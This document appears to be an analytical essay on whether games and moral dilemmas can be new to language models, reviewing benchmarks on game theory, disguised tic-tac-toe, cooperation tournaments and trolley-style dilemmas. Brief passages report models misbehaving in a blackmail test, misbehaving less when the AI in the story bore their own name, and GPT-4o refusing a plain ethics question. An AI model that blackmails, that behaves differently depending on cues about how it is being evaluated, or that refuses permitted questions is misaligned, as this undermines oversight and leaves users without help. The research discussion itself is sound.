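A deeper objection concerns the list of features. In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If we expect the next one to be green, we are assuming that "green" describes a real similarity and "grue" doesn't, which we can't learn from the emeralds.

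The same trick works on games. We can call a game "prunt" if it is a prisoner's dilemma written before 2030 or a stag hunt written later. If our list of features includes "prunt" but not payoffs, a stag hunt from 2031 has the same structure as every prisoner's dilemma in the training data. By choosing strange enough features, we can make any two situations match or differ.

Gentner recognised part of this problem. Logically, we can rewrite a relation among three things as an attribute of one complex thing, so the line between attributes and relations depends on how we describe a situation. Gentner answered that the description should reflect how people think about the situation. That is a good answer for a theory of human analogy, but a language model may not divide situations up as people do.

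A more general reply is to choose the list according to the behaviour we want to predict. A list is good enough for a behaviour B if knowing anything more about a situation x would not change the probability of B:

P(B | x) = P(B | φ(x))

where φ(x) stands for the listed features of x. For a selfish player who plays the prisoner's dilemma once, the order of the payoffs is enough. If the same two players meet every week, it isn't. Suppose a bakery that undercuts its neighbour earns $1,000 instead of $500. The order of the payoffs is unchanged, but the bakeries could now take turns undercutting each other and average $500 a week, which beats the $400 they earn by both keeping prices high. The change makes no difference to the single game and a large one to the repeated game.

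The same change can be superficial for one reasoner and structural for another. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved less when the AI in the story was called Claude, though the temptation was the same. The name would be irrelevant to an ideal reasoner, but anyone predicting that model's behavior has to count it among the features that matter. People arguing about a moral dilemma often disagree about which features matter.

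Researchers can choose features by their effect on behaviour without returning to the circular definition that calls an input new whenever the model fails on it. They can use some situations to choose the list and different ones to test its predictions. If changing the names in a hundred games never affects a model's choices, they can predict that it won't in the next hundred, and those games could prove them wrong.

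This does not fully answer Goodman. A feature that made no difference in any test, perhaps a real chance to escape, could still make one later. Goodman's solution was to trust words like "green" because people have long used them to make successful predictions, whereas nobody has used "grue". Researchers have no such record for the categories a language model uses internally. They can test whether a model treats a bakery and a prison alike, but they have to think of the comparison first.

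## Whether a game can be new to a model that has read game theory

Games are useful for studying structural novelty because mathematicians can count them. If a catalogue lists every game of some kind, no game of that kind will have a structure that is new to a model trained on the catalogue, however strange the story around it.

Familiarity with a game might affect a player's skill differently from its inclination to cooperate. Skill is the ability to work out which choices lead to which results. Two equally skilled players can still treat a partner differently, and someone who has learned from a book how to solve the prisoner's dilemma could still either cooperate or defect when playing it.

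### Counting the games

Suppose two players have two choices each, choose at the same time and play once. Each player ranks the four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) without ties, and only the rankings matter. There are 4! = 24 ways to rank four outcomes, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible tables. Swapping the rows, the columns or both changes only the order in which the choices are listed, so each game appears four times and there are 144 distinct games. Twelve of these are the same for both players, and the other 132 form 66 pairs that differ only in which player is which. That leaves 78 games if the players are interchangeable.

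Anatol Rapoport and Melvyn Guyer listed all 78 two-by-two games in 1966, classifying them by how each player ranks the four outcomes, without ties. The count is 144 if swapping the players' roles makes a different game. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) describes later catalogues, including a 2005 "periodic table" that arranges the 144 games in a grid so that neighbours have similar properties. *Game theory analysis when playing the wrong game* (2023) prints the 78 as plain rows of numbers, and *TMGBench* (2024) tests language models on all 144. No two-by-two game classified this way is new to a model trained on this literature.

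The same reasoning works for larger games. If one player has m choices and the other has n, there are mn outcomes, and each player can rank them in (mn)! ways. There are m! orders for the rows and n! for the columns. Because no two outcomes tie, every reordering produces a different table, so each game appears exactly m! × n! times:

number of games = ((mn)!)² / (m! n!)

| Choices | Games |
|---|---|
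| 2 and 2 | 144 |
| 2 and 3 | 43,200 |
| 3 and 3 | 3,657,830,400 |
| 4 and 4 | About 7.6 × 10²³ |

Williams computed the exact number of three-by-three games with interchangeable players and describes it as "nearly two billion", about half the figure in the table. A corpus of 22 trillion tokens could hold all of them, but nobody has had a reason to write most of them down. In *Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, Bárány, Lee and Shubik saw no evident use for listing games in which each player has more than two choices. The four-by-four games are too numerous for any corpus to hold.

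The count of 144 is low even for games in which each player has two choices. Allowing ties in the rankings raises the count of 78 to 726, according to *Visualizing 2x2 Normal-Form Games* (2024). Rankings also leave out the size of the payoffs, which matters when players meet repeatedly, and the catalogue doesn't cover games in which players talk, have hidden information or take turns.

### Solving a game that nobody has described

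A game that appears in no book can still be easy to solve. In this example, each of two players chooses A, B or C. The table gives one player's rankings of the nine outcomes from 1 to 9, and the other player's rankings are the mirror image.

| Own choice | Other chooses A | Other chooses B | Other chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 9 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 2 | 1 |

C is worse than B whatever the other player does, so game theorists say that B strictly dominates C. As *The graph structure of two-player games* (2022) explains, deleting dominated choices turns a game into a smaller one. Deleting C leaves a prisoner's dilemma in which A is cooperation and B is defection. The payoffs are 9 for defecting alone, 8 for cooperating together, 5 for defecting together and 3 for cooperating alone. B now dominates A, and deleting A leaves each player with only B. *Dominance Solvability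 in Random Games* (2021) calls games that end this way dominance solvable, and measures their complexity by the number of rounds of deletion.

Many games can't be reduced this way, but standard methods exist for them too. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices such that neither player could do better by changing only their own. To find one, we can mark each player's best reply to every choice by the other and look for a cell with both marks. This method uses very little of the information in the table. With three choices each, a player's best replies can form 3³ = 27 patterns, so all 3.7 billion games fall into 27 × 27 = 729 combined patterns. Peterson (2005), in *A Complete Characterization of Nash Solutions in Ordinal Games*, used a similar simplification to sort the three-by-three games into those with one equilibrium, several or none. Games with none still have an equilibrium in which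 the players randomise, and textbooks explain how to find it.

Some larger classes can still be examined completely. Only 9!/3! = 60,480 three-by-three games look the same to both players. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026) analysed all of them and found that 56,000 have at least one equilibrium in which neither player randomises.

So an undescribed game can have a new list of rankings but a familiar pattern of best replies, and a model that has learned the method may not need to have seen either. However, the method doesn't settle whether to cooperate. In the example, it leads both players to B although both would prefer the result of both choosing A, so a model could follow every step correctly and still choose A.

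### Tic-tac-toe in disguise

Disguising a game can show how much a model's skill depends on recognising it. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) built a testing system called PlyBench and used it to give nine language models several versions of tic-tac-toe. Tic-tac-toe is zero-sum, so there is nothing to cooperate about and the results concern only skill.

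The mildest disguise replaced X and O with B and W and left out the game's name. In the number game, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is tic-tac-toe because we can arrange the numbers in a magic square:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

Every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other set of three different numbers from 1 to 9 does. So claiming a number is the same as marking a square, and holding a winning set is the same as completing a line.

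The number game is a well-known puzzle too, so Rada and Lisý also added 5 to every number, which makes the winning total 30. The last version used the numbers 1 to 9 again but presented them as jump lengths for crossing a river 15 units wide. Players claim lengths, and a player wins when three of their lengths add up to exactly 15.

Rada and Lisý had each model play 100 games of every version against a program that never makes a mistake. The table gives the percentage of the model's moves that were optimal, ignoring positions where every legal move was equally good. The figure in brackets is the percentage of summaries of the model's reasoning that named tic-tac-toe.

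| Model | Ordinary game | Number game | Shifted numbers | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 (93) | 78.5 (42) | 84.4 (48) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 (92) | 99.1 (26) | 70.3 (19) |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 90.1 | 90.1 (95) | 77.9 (54) | 83.5 (74) |
| GPT-5 mini | 92.2 | 96.7 (59) | 97.1 (58) | 95.3 (86) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5 | 100 (83) | 99.5 (41) | 100 (76) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 (100) | 98.6 (63) | 72.1 (44) |
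| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 (58) | 99.5 (44) | 99.1 (71) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 (99) | 100 (83) | 100 (98) |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 (91) | 93.7 (28) | 95.9 (76) |

How often the models recognized the game often did not match how well they played it. Averaged over the nine models, shifting the numbers cut the naming rate from 86% to 49%, but optimal play fell only from 97% to 94%. In the river story, the models named the game more often than with shifted numbers (66%) but played optimally less often (89%). GPT-OSS named tic-tac-toe in three-quarters of its river summaries and still made a mistake on about one move in six.

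The naming rates are lower bounds on recognition, since a model can recognise a game without mentioning it. Some of the good play with shifted numbers may have relied on knowledge of tic-tac-toe. But unstated recognition can't explain why models that did name the game played it badly.

Rada and Lisý conclude that changing the surface makes little difference to performance. This fits the three strongest models but not some of the others. Flash Lite and Qwen went from almost perfect play in the number game to errors on nearly three moves in ten in the river story, which uses the same numbers and the same total. They may have misread the rules. The number game makes it clear that any three of a player's numbers can win, but a reader of the river story could easily think that the jumps happen in the order the player claims them, so that a bad first jump ruins the crossing. If so, the new wording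 led these models to solve a different problem.

The disguises also made the game take more effort, even where they didn't reduce accuracy. GPT-5.4 wrote about 800 tokens per move in the ordinary game and 3,600 in the river story, but it played optimally at least 98% of the time in both. A researcher who looked only at its moves might conclude that both versions were equally familiar to it.

### Playing a famous game badly

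The same experiments included a version of Nim in which players remove stones from piles and whoever takes the last stone loses. A short calculation on the pile sizes gives the best move in nearly every position. Rada and Lisý disguised the piles as light bulbs that players dim, as targets that players build up to, and as characters escaping across a grid. The strongest models played almost perfectly in every version. GLM-5.2 did so in the building version even though only 71% of its summaries named Nim.

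Connect Four is at least as famous, but it has no such short calculation. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each played ten games against a search program that played well but not perfectly. They lost all thirty, after an average of about ten moves each, when perfect play would have lasted at least twenty. All three had won every game against an opponent that moved at random, so they understood the rules. Newer models may well do better, but these results show that a model can know a lot about a game without being able to play it well.

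A familiar game also contains unfamiliar positions. In ordinary tic-tac-toe, GPT-OSS drew 80 of 100 games against the perfect program but only 68 against a weaker one, mostly because it gave unusable answers in 23 games against the weaker program and only 8 against the perfect one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker program's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training data. This is plausible, but the other models showed no such pattern.

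### Games generated by the thousand

Another way to get new games is to generate far more than anyone could have written about. Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, started from a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20 shekels. Each receives that amount, and a player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other also gets a bonus. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, a player who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on, so the choice suggests how many steps ahead a player has reasoned.

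Manning and Horton varied six features, such as the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rule for winning it, and combined them in every possible way to get 883,320 games. Some reward cooperation, some are purely competitive, and many have a dominant choice. They drew 1,500 games at random and had 4,500 people each play one.

They aimed to predict what people would do, which requires a different skill from playing well. They gave GPT-4o, a model from 2024, instructions describing people who reason different numbers of steps ahead, and chose the mixture of instructions that best matched fewer than 200 human choices in the original game. In the average new game, the resulting agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times the probability that GPT-4o gave without the instructions, 1.38 times the probability given by the Nash equilibrium, and 1.48 times that given by an established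 theory of limited reasoning.

Without instructions, GPT-4o overwhelmingly asked for 19 in two earlier variants of the original game. In new versions with a range of 1 to 10, it often chose 9, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a memorised answer, such as choosing one below the maximum. However, this rule often predicted people's choices poorly.

To show what pure memorisation would look like, Manning and Horton also created ten agents, each of which always chose one fixed number from 11 to 20, and mixed them to match the original human data exactly. This mixture predicted the two earlier variants worse than GPT-4o did without any instructions.

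Because the 1,500 games were a random sample, the results support conclusions about the other 881,820 games in the family, but not about games outside it. Nearly all the games in the family are probably absent from GPT-4o's training data, but each is a variation on a published game, so they are new mostly as combinations of familiar features.

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, is designed to make games unfamiliar by withholding the rules. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and a few possible actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. A model therefore can't match a written description of the rules to a game it has read about. The games still contain features familiar from other video games, such as objects and obstacles. A model might also fail because it has trouble reading the grid. The games have only one player, so scores don't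 measure an inclination to cooperate.

### Tournaments against unknown opponents

Some researchers argue that a well-known game becomes new when the opponents are unpredictable. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In most, two language models played against each other and ten strategies from the literature, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. After each phase, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them.

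Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that remembering the literature would help the models little. The models played against other language models, whose play nobody had described, and against a player that moved at random. The chance of a match ending after each round also varied between tournaments, which changed the value of building trust. The models explained nearly 32,000 moves, often discussing how long the match might last and what kind of opponent they faced.

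The best objection is that a model can memorise a rule without memorising any match. Tit-for-tat needs no information about an opponent except its last move, so it works against players nobody has ever described. Textbooks also explain how the chance of another round should affect play. Suppose the match continues with probability δ, and the opponent cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. With the tournament's payoffs, which were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected totals are

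always cooperating: 3 / (1 − δ)

always defecting: 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperation is at least as good as defection when δ ≥ 1/2. The tournaments used ending probabilities of 10%, 25% and 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The table compares this threshold with how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Can cooperation pay against this opponent? | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
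|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Yes | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | Yes | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | No | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's sudden change is what the textbook recommends, so it can't show that the model went beyond the textbook. On one of the rare occasions when Gemini cooperated in the shortest matches, it cited tit-for-tat by name and praised it as nice, retaliatory and forgiving, the standard terms in the literature. It also miscalculated the expected length of the match as 4 rounds instead of 1.33. Payne and Alloui-Cros reasonably treat the mistake as evidence that the written reasoning affected the move. But the same passage shows that the model was drawing on the literature as it reasoned.

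A better test would change the payoffs so that a general impression of the literature gives the wrong answer. If mutual defection pays 2 instead of 1, the threshold rises from 1/2 to 2/3. In matches that continue with probability 0.6, cooperating against the same opponent earns 7.5 points under either set of payoffs, while defecting earns 6.5 under the standard payoffs and 8 under the new ones. A model that had learned only that long matches favour cooperation would have no reason to change its play, while one that knew the formula could adjust. The second model would still be applying a familiar method to new numbers, as with the three-by-three games.

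Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, used many more opponents (240 published strategies), but they told the models in the prompt that the game was an iterated prisoner's dilemma, so the extra opponents do little to rule out recall.

The tournaments show that two models that have learned the same game can play it very differently. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when cooperation was least rewarding, and the other players eliminated it. In one explanation it mentioned the 75% chance that the match would end and then cooperated to build trust. Its instructions were to maximise its score, so it may have reasoned badly, or an inclination to cooperate may have outweighed the calculation. We can't tell which from its moves alone. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with models that are now old.

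### Familiar games and the inclination to cooperate

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games. The prompts described the payoffs in words and labelled the choices with neutral letters. The models scored fairly alike on measures of strategic reasoning and on coordination, where all scores fell between 0.62 and 0.85. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

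All these models have presumably read about the prisoner's dilemma many times, so ignorance of the game is unlikely to explain the differences between them. Affonso also compared successive models from the same developer. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, and rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In the OpenAI models, cooperation fell 33-fold but defection only about doubled, so Affonso is mistaken in warning that a customer who upgrades would get a model that "defects 33 times more frequently". The changes are still large, and reading game theory evidently doesn't determine how much a model cooperates.

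The pattern of play is more informative than the overall rate. Each match lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperated overall | 71.5% | 56.2% | 1.5% |
| After the other player cooperated | 92.8% | 77.5% | 2.1% |
| After the other player defected | 4.5% | 2.8% | 1.0% |
| In the final round | 56.9% | 0% | Under 3% |

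Nobody can punish a defection in the final round of a ten-round game, so a selfish player should defect there. A selfish player who expects defection in round ten then has no reason to cooperate in round nine, and so on back to the start. Gemini 3 Pro acted on this argument only in the last round, and Claude Opus 4.6 often didn't act on it at all. Affonso suggests that Claude may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that it may not have applied the argument.

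Part of the "48-fold" gap in cooperation that Affonso reports between Claude and GPT-5 Nano may come from their opponents. Affonso tested nine of the strongest models only against programmed strategies, while the other sixteen, including GPT-5 Nano, also played one another. Claude's cooperation rate depended heavily on its opponent's. Going by the rates in the table, Claude would cooperate about 84% of the time with a partner who cooperated in 90% of rounds, and about 22% of the time with one who cooperated in 20%. GPT-5 Nano would rarely cooperate with either, so the two models clearly differ. The strongest models also played each combination of game and opponent only once.

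Affonso attributes the models' similar skill to pretraining and their different levels of cooperation to each developer's post-training. This fits the results, but a direct test would need to compare the same models before and after post-training. The study also doesn't show whether a model that cooperates in a standard game would do so in an unfamiliar one, because Affonso planned versions with cover stories but didn't run them at scale.

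### Testing skill and inclination separately

Recognising a game could make a model more or less cooperative. A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma might give the textbook answer and defect, or it might treat the game as a test of character and cooperate. In both cases, it would be responding to a famous example, and its behaviour might not carry over to a situation that nobody has named.

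An experimenter could check this by giving a model both the undescribed game with choices A, B and C and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, and asking which choice gives the best result against each possible move by the other player. A wrong answer would suggest a lack of skill. If the model answered correctly in both games but cooperated in only one, the difference would be a matter of inclination, and recognition could be the cause. The third choice could also be the cause, so the experimenter would need to test a version of the ordinary dilemma with a useless third option.

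Such games are hard to put into realistic stories. Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023), in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, asked paid workers and a version of GPT-3 to write stories with the structure of particular games. Only 34% of the model's prisoner's dilemmas passed a check by human raters. The checks were also unreliable, and in the worst case judges accepted 85% of the stories that were not prisoner's dilemmas. Current models would probably write better stories, but an experimenter who doesn't verify the structure could easily mistake a change in the game for a change in the model's inclination.

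Some games are also hard to fit into a natural story. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Chan and his colleagues found it extremely difficult to invent convincing reasons why the proposer would lose their share too. They changed the rules to let the proposer keep it after a rejection, so their more realistic stories tested a different game.

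## Whether a moral dilemma can be new

Nobody has a complete list of moral dilemmas like the one mathematicians can make of two-by-two games. Philosophers have a stock of famous cases, each with decades of published commentary. A model trained on that commentary could answer the famous cases well and still mishandle a dilemma that nobody has discussed.

### The trolley and the footbridge

The best-known case began with Foot's 1967 article, and the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson later retold it. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), a project that gives psychological tests to language models, uses Thomson's wording as a prompt. The driver of a trolley whose brakes have failed sees five workmen on the track ahead. The driver can turn onto a side track, but that would kill one workman there. Is it permissible to turn?

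In the footbridge case, someone stands on a bridge over the track beside a large stranger and can save the five only by pushing the stranger in front of the trolley. Both choices kill one person to save five, yet most people approve of turning the trolley and disapprove of pushing.

One explanation is that pushing uses a person as a means. The plan would fail if the stranger dodged, whereas turning would still save the five if the workman on the side track jumped clear, so the workman's death is a side effect. Another explanation is that pushing takes personal force. Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, generally think that neither difference matters in itself.

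*Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that seven of eight models would pull the lever to divert the trolley, and the eighth declined to choose. Across the two cases, the models also gave weight to personal force and intention, as people do. A competent moral reasoner might answer this way, but so would a model repeating ethics textbooks and other published commentary. Thomson's wording can even be traced to its origin, since it says that "Mrs. Foot has arranged that there is one track workman" on the side track. *R.U.Psycho?* also includes an equivalent story about an airplane crash, which changes only the surface details.

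### The facsimile problem

In February 2026, Haas and colleagues from Google DeepMind and several universities published a roadmap in *Nature* for testing the moral competence of language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of one researcher's university, the roadmap distinguishes moral performance, which means producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which means producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The terms come from linguistics, where Noam Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's underlying knowledge of a language and "performance" for the use of that knowledge in particular situations (*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, 2026).

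Haas and colleagues use the term "facsimile problem" for the difficulty of telling moral reasoning from the reproduction of training data. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes it slightly differently, as the risk that a model imitates the form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. A model could have either fault without the other. It might reason afresh each time it is asked about a case and reach different conclusions, or it might consistently apply a rule it had copied. Researchers can use new cases to help detect copying and repeated questions to help detect instability.

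The roadmap therefore calls for questions that models haven't seen, written so that guessing the expected answer doesn't work. UAB Reporter mentions an example about artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother. This seems to describe a man who donates sperm so that his infertile son can have a child, which would make the son a genetic half-brother of the child he is raising. Like the prison version of the stag hunt, the case looks familiar in a way that suggests the wrong answer. A model that relied on resemblance might object to incest, but no relatives have had sex, and the child's genetic parents are not related to each other. It would be better to ask whether anyone pressured the son's partner and what the family will tell the child.

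Haas and colleagues also want researchers to vary relevant and irrelevant details separately. For example, lying to a spouse is usually wrong but usually acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, so adding the party should change a competent model's judgment. Moving the lie from a Monday to a Tuesday should leave the judgment unchanged.

Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author of the roadmap, does not believe that current AI systems have moral competence. The facsimile problem alone can't support that conclusion, because if existing tests can't distinguish competence from imitation, good results on them could come from either.

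### The structure of a dilemma

The structure of a dilemma consists of the considerations that bear on the verdict and the way they combine. New combinations would matter little if considerations simply added up. Suppose each consideration i had a fixed weight wᵢ, negative if it counted against an action, and an action was permissible whenever

Σ wᵢcᵢ > 0

where cᵢ is how strongly the consideration applies. A reasoner who had learned the weights from stock cases could then settle any new case. In practice, considerations often change each other's force. Deception normally counts against an action, but a surprise party depends on it. A patient's consent turns cutting someone with a knife from an assault into surgery. Studying each consideration alone may not teach a reasoner what happens when they meet.

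If the five workmen in the trolley case are laying cable on a Tuesday instead of repairing the track on a Monday, the verdict shouldn't change, because neither the task nor the day bears on it.

Now suppose the five people on the track have seen the trolley and have time to step off. Turning would kill one person and save nobody, so the driver should go straight on. A model that matches this version to the familiar story and gives the usual answer, which is to turn, will get it wrong.

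In the last version, all six workmen knew that the brakes on this line sometimes fail. That morning they drew lots for the one job on the side track and agreed that the winner would be safe there. If the brakes then fail, may the driver turn onto the side track?

Saving the greater number and respecting a fair draw are both familiar considerations. In lifeboat stories, people draw lots to decide who will die so that the rest can live, so respecting the draw also saves the greater number. Here, respecting the draw means that five people die instead of one. But the draw also provides an argument for turning. Before it took place, each man had a 5/6 chance of ending up on the main track. If the brakes failed, his chance of dying would be 5/6 with a driver who went straight on and 1/6 with a driver who turned. All six therefore had reason to want a driver who would turn. But they had also agreed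 to protect the winner, who relied on that agreement.

Neither the trolley case nor the lifeboat case settles this. Philosophers have written about lotteries and about choosing rules before people know their own positions, so a web corpus may contain something similar. But a good answer on either side has to address the draw.

### Dilemmas from templates

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) describe OffTheRails, an early attempt to produce dilemmas in bulk, in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*. They started from diagrams of cause and effect that differed in three ways: whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether it would have happened anyway, and whether the main character caused it or failed to prevent it. GPT-4 then filled in the details, giving eight versions of each of 50 scenarios, or 400 items.

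In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park, but residents would temporarily lose access to it. In another version, the city would have closed the park anyway. In a third, a colleague plans the renovation and Noor doesn't prevent it.

One hundred people, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 judged versions of ten scenarios. Both the people and the models found harm less permissible when it was a means to an end and when it was avoidable. For the people, whether the harm was avoidable mattered more than twice as much as whether it was a means. They found failing to prevent harm no more permissible than causing it, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

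The story about Noor's park was probably new to both models, but its structure was not, because the templates used three distinctions that philosophers and psychologists had studied for decades. OffTheRails therefore shows that models could apply known distinctions to new stories, but it does not test how they handle considerations that interact in an unfamiliar way.

### One dilemma, many prompts

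A researcher needs to know how much a model's answers vary on familiar dilemmas before attributing a strange answer to novelty. Himmelreich (2026) measured this variation for the trolley and footbridge cases in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl had reported in 2025 that a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, was more utilitarian than GPT-4o. Their prompt named the trolley problem without describing it, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and requested a yes or no.

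Himmelreich tried that prompt and three variations on four OpenAI models, asking each question 100 times. One variation reversed the order of "yes" and "no", another described the case instead of naming it, and the last asked whether the action was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" answers for three of the models. Of these, only o3-mini is a reasoning model.

| | Original | Reversed | Described | "Permissible" |
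|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley: GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley: GPT-4o mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley: o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge: GPT-4o mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge: o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |

With the original trolley prompt, GPT-4o refused or gave no clear answer 69% of the time. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training, which makes the model wary of requests for advice. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version that told the story also asked for advice, and GPT-4o always said yes. Naming the famous case without telling its story seems to have contributed.

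Some of the variation may be reasonable. An action can be permissible without being what somebody should do, so GPT-4o mini could call pushing permissible and still advise against it without contradicting itself. But that model also said yes to the trolley question when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its answers may reveal little about ethics. Answers also varied by date. The same version of GPT-4o, given the same prompt, said yes 30% of the time on March 5 and 14% on March 14.

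All these models had presumably trained on plenty of text about trolley problems, so novelty cannot explain the swings. A similar swing on an unfamiliar dilemma would therefore be poor evidence that unfamiliarity had caused it.

Less famous dilemmas show the same problem. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The posts dated from early 2025, so the models were less likely to have trained on them, although the forum's archive contains years of similar quarrels. Minor edits, such as changing the weather in the story, changed 7.5% of verdicts. Retelling the story from a different point of view changed 24.3%, and asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% in a smaller sample.

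Even minor edits probably had some effect on the models' verdicts, though Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the 7.5% of verdicts that changed as noise, because the models were inconsistent on 8.3% of unedited posts. The 8.3% includes every post on which any of three attempts differed, while the 7.5% comes from comparing a single new verdict with the usual one. If both were measured the second way, the noise would be lower.

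### Finding the facts that matter

Writers of moral test cases usually show the reader which facts matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) calls the ability to pick out those facts among many details moral sensitivity, and argues that most tests leave it out. An earlier version of the paper (2025) lists ways writers highlight the important facts, such as omitting the weather and the furniture, using loaded words like "steal", and ending with an explicit choice. Readers also assume that anything left in a short story is there for a reason. The OffTheRails stories even include the statement that the main character "faces a moral dilemma".

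Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments with six models from 2024 and early 2025. The first used 12 published cases, including three from OffTheRails. For the second, they selected stories from an unpublished collection, had GPT-4o remove morally loaded language, and asked a moral philosopher to choose the best 12. These cases mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones.

In each experiment, nearly 600 people compared pairs of answers without knowing who or what had written them. Some answers came from members of the public, and in the second experiment some came from professional philosophers. A statistical model then gave each source a strength β, so that the chance of an assessor preferring source i to source j was

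1 / (1 + exp(βⱼ − βᵢ))

The table converts the published strengths into the chance that an assessor would rate a model above the public at identifying the morally important features. A dash marks a difference that is not statistically significant.

| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | – |
| o1 | 56% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
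| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – |

The reversal is real but modest. The second set of cases was newer than the first and contained more irrelevant detail, so either difference could explain the lower scores. Separating the two effects would require testing both published and unpublished cases, each with and without irrelevant detail. Twelve cases is also a very small sample, and GPT-4o may have benefited from having rewritten the stories it then analysed.

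Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, later tested the effect of noise alone in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 cases about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Each concern can appear as a virtue or a vice, which gives ten single themes and 40 pairs that combine different concerns. This set of themes and pairs is the closest equivalent to a catalogue of two-by-two games, but it doesn't combine more than two themes or specify how paired themes interact.

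Kilov and colleagues asked eight models from 2026 to list the morally relevant features of each case, with and without distractions such as an emotional anecdote, extra details or an unrelated chat. A separate program measured how similar in meaning the two lists were, on a scale where 1 is identical. Average similarity was between 0.80 and 0.86, compared with 0.57 to 0.69 for lists about unrelated cases. The distractions often changed how many features the models listed, but the researchers conclude that the moral content remained stable.

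An average can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of the plain case. In the noisy version, nine have a match that scores 0.88, while the tenth is missing and its closest match scores only 0.61. The average is still 0.85, near the top of the reported range, even if the missing feature decides the case. The result is good evidence that distractions don't derail current models, but weaker evidence that the models retain every fact that matters.

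The experiment also tested only written analysis. A model can identify an act as wrong and still commit it, as models did in the blackmail test.

### Scoring without an agreed answer

A model's answer to a new moral dilemma seems impossible to score, because if people haven't discussed a similar case, there may be no agreed answer to compare it with.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar respond in *Beyond Verdicts* that researchers should judge whether answers are reasonable and consistent instead of comparing them with a supposed ground truth. In the case of the six workmen, a researcher can do this without knowing whether the driver may turn, as long as they know that the day of the week is irrelevant and that turning would be wrong if the five could step aside.

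One way to score a model on changes like these is c_rel − c_irr. Here c_rel is the share of relevant changes that alter the model's verdict, counting only changes that ought to alter it, and c_irr is the share of irrelevant changes that alter it.

| Behaviour | c_rel | c_irr | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Responds only to relevant changes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

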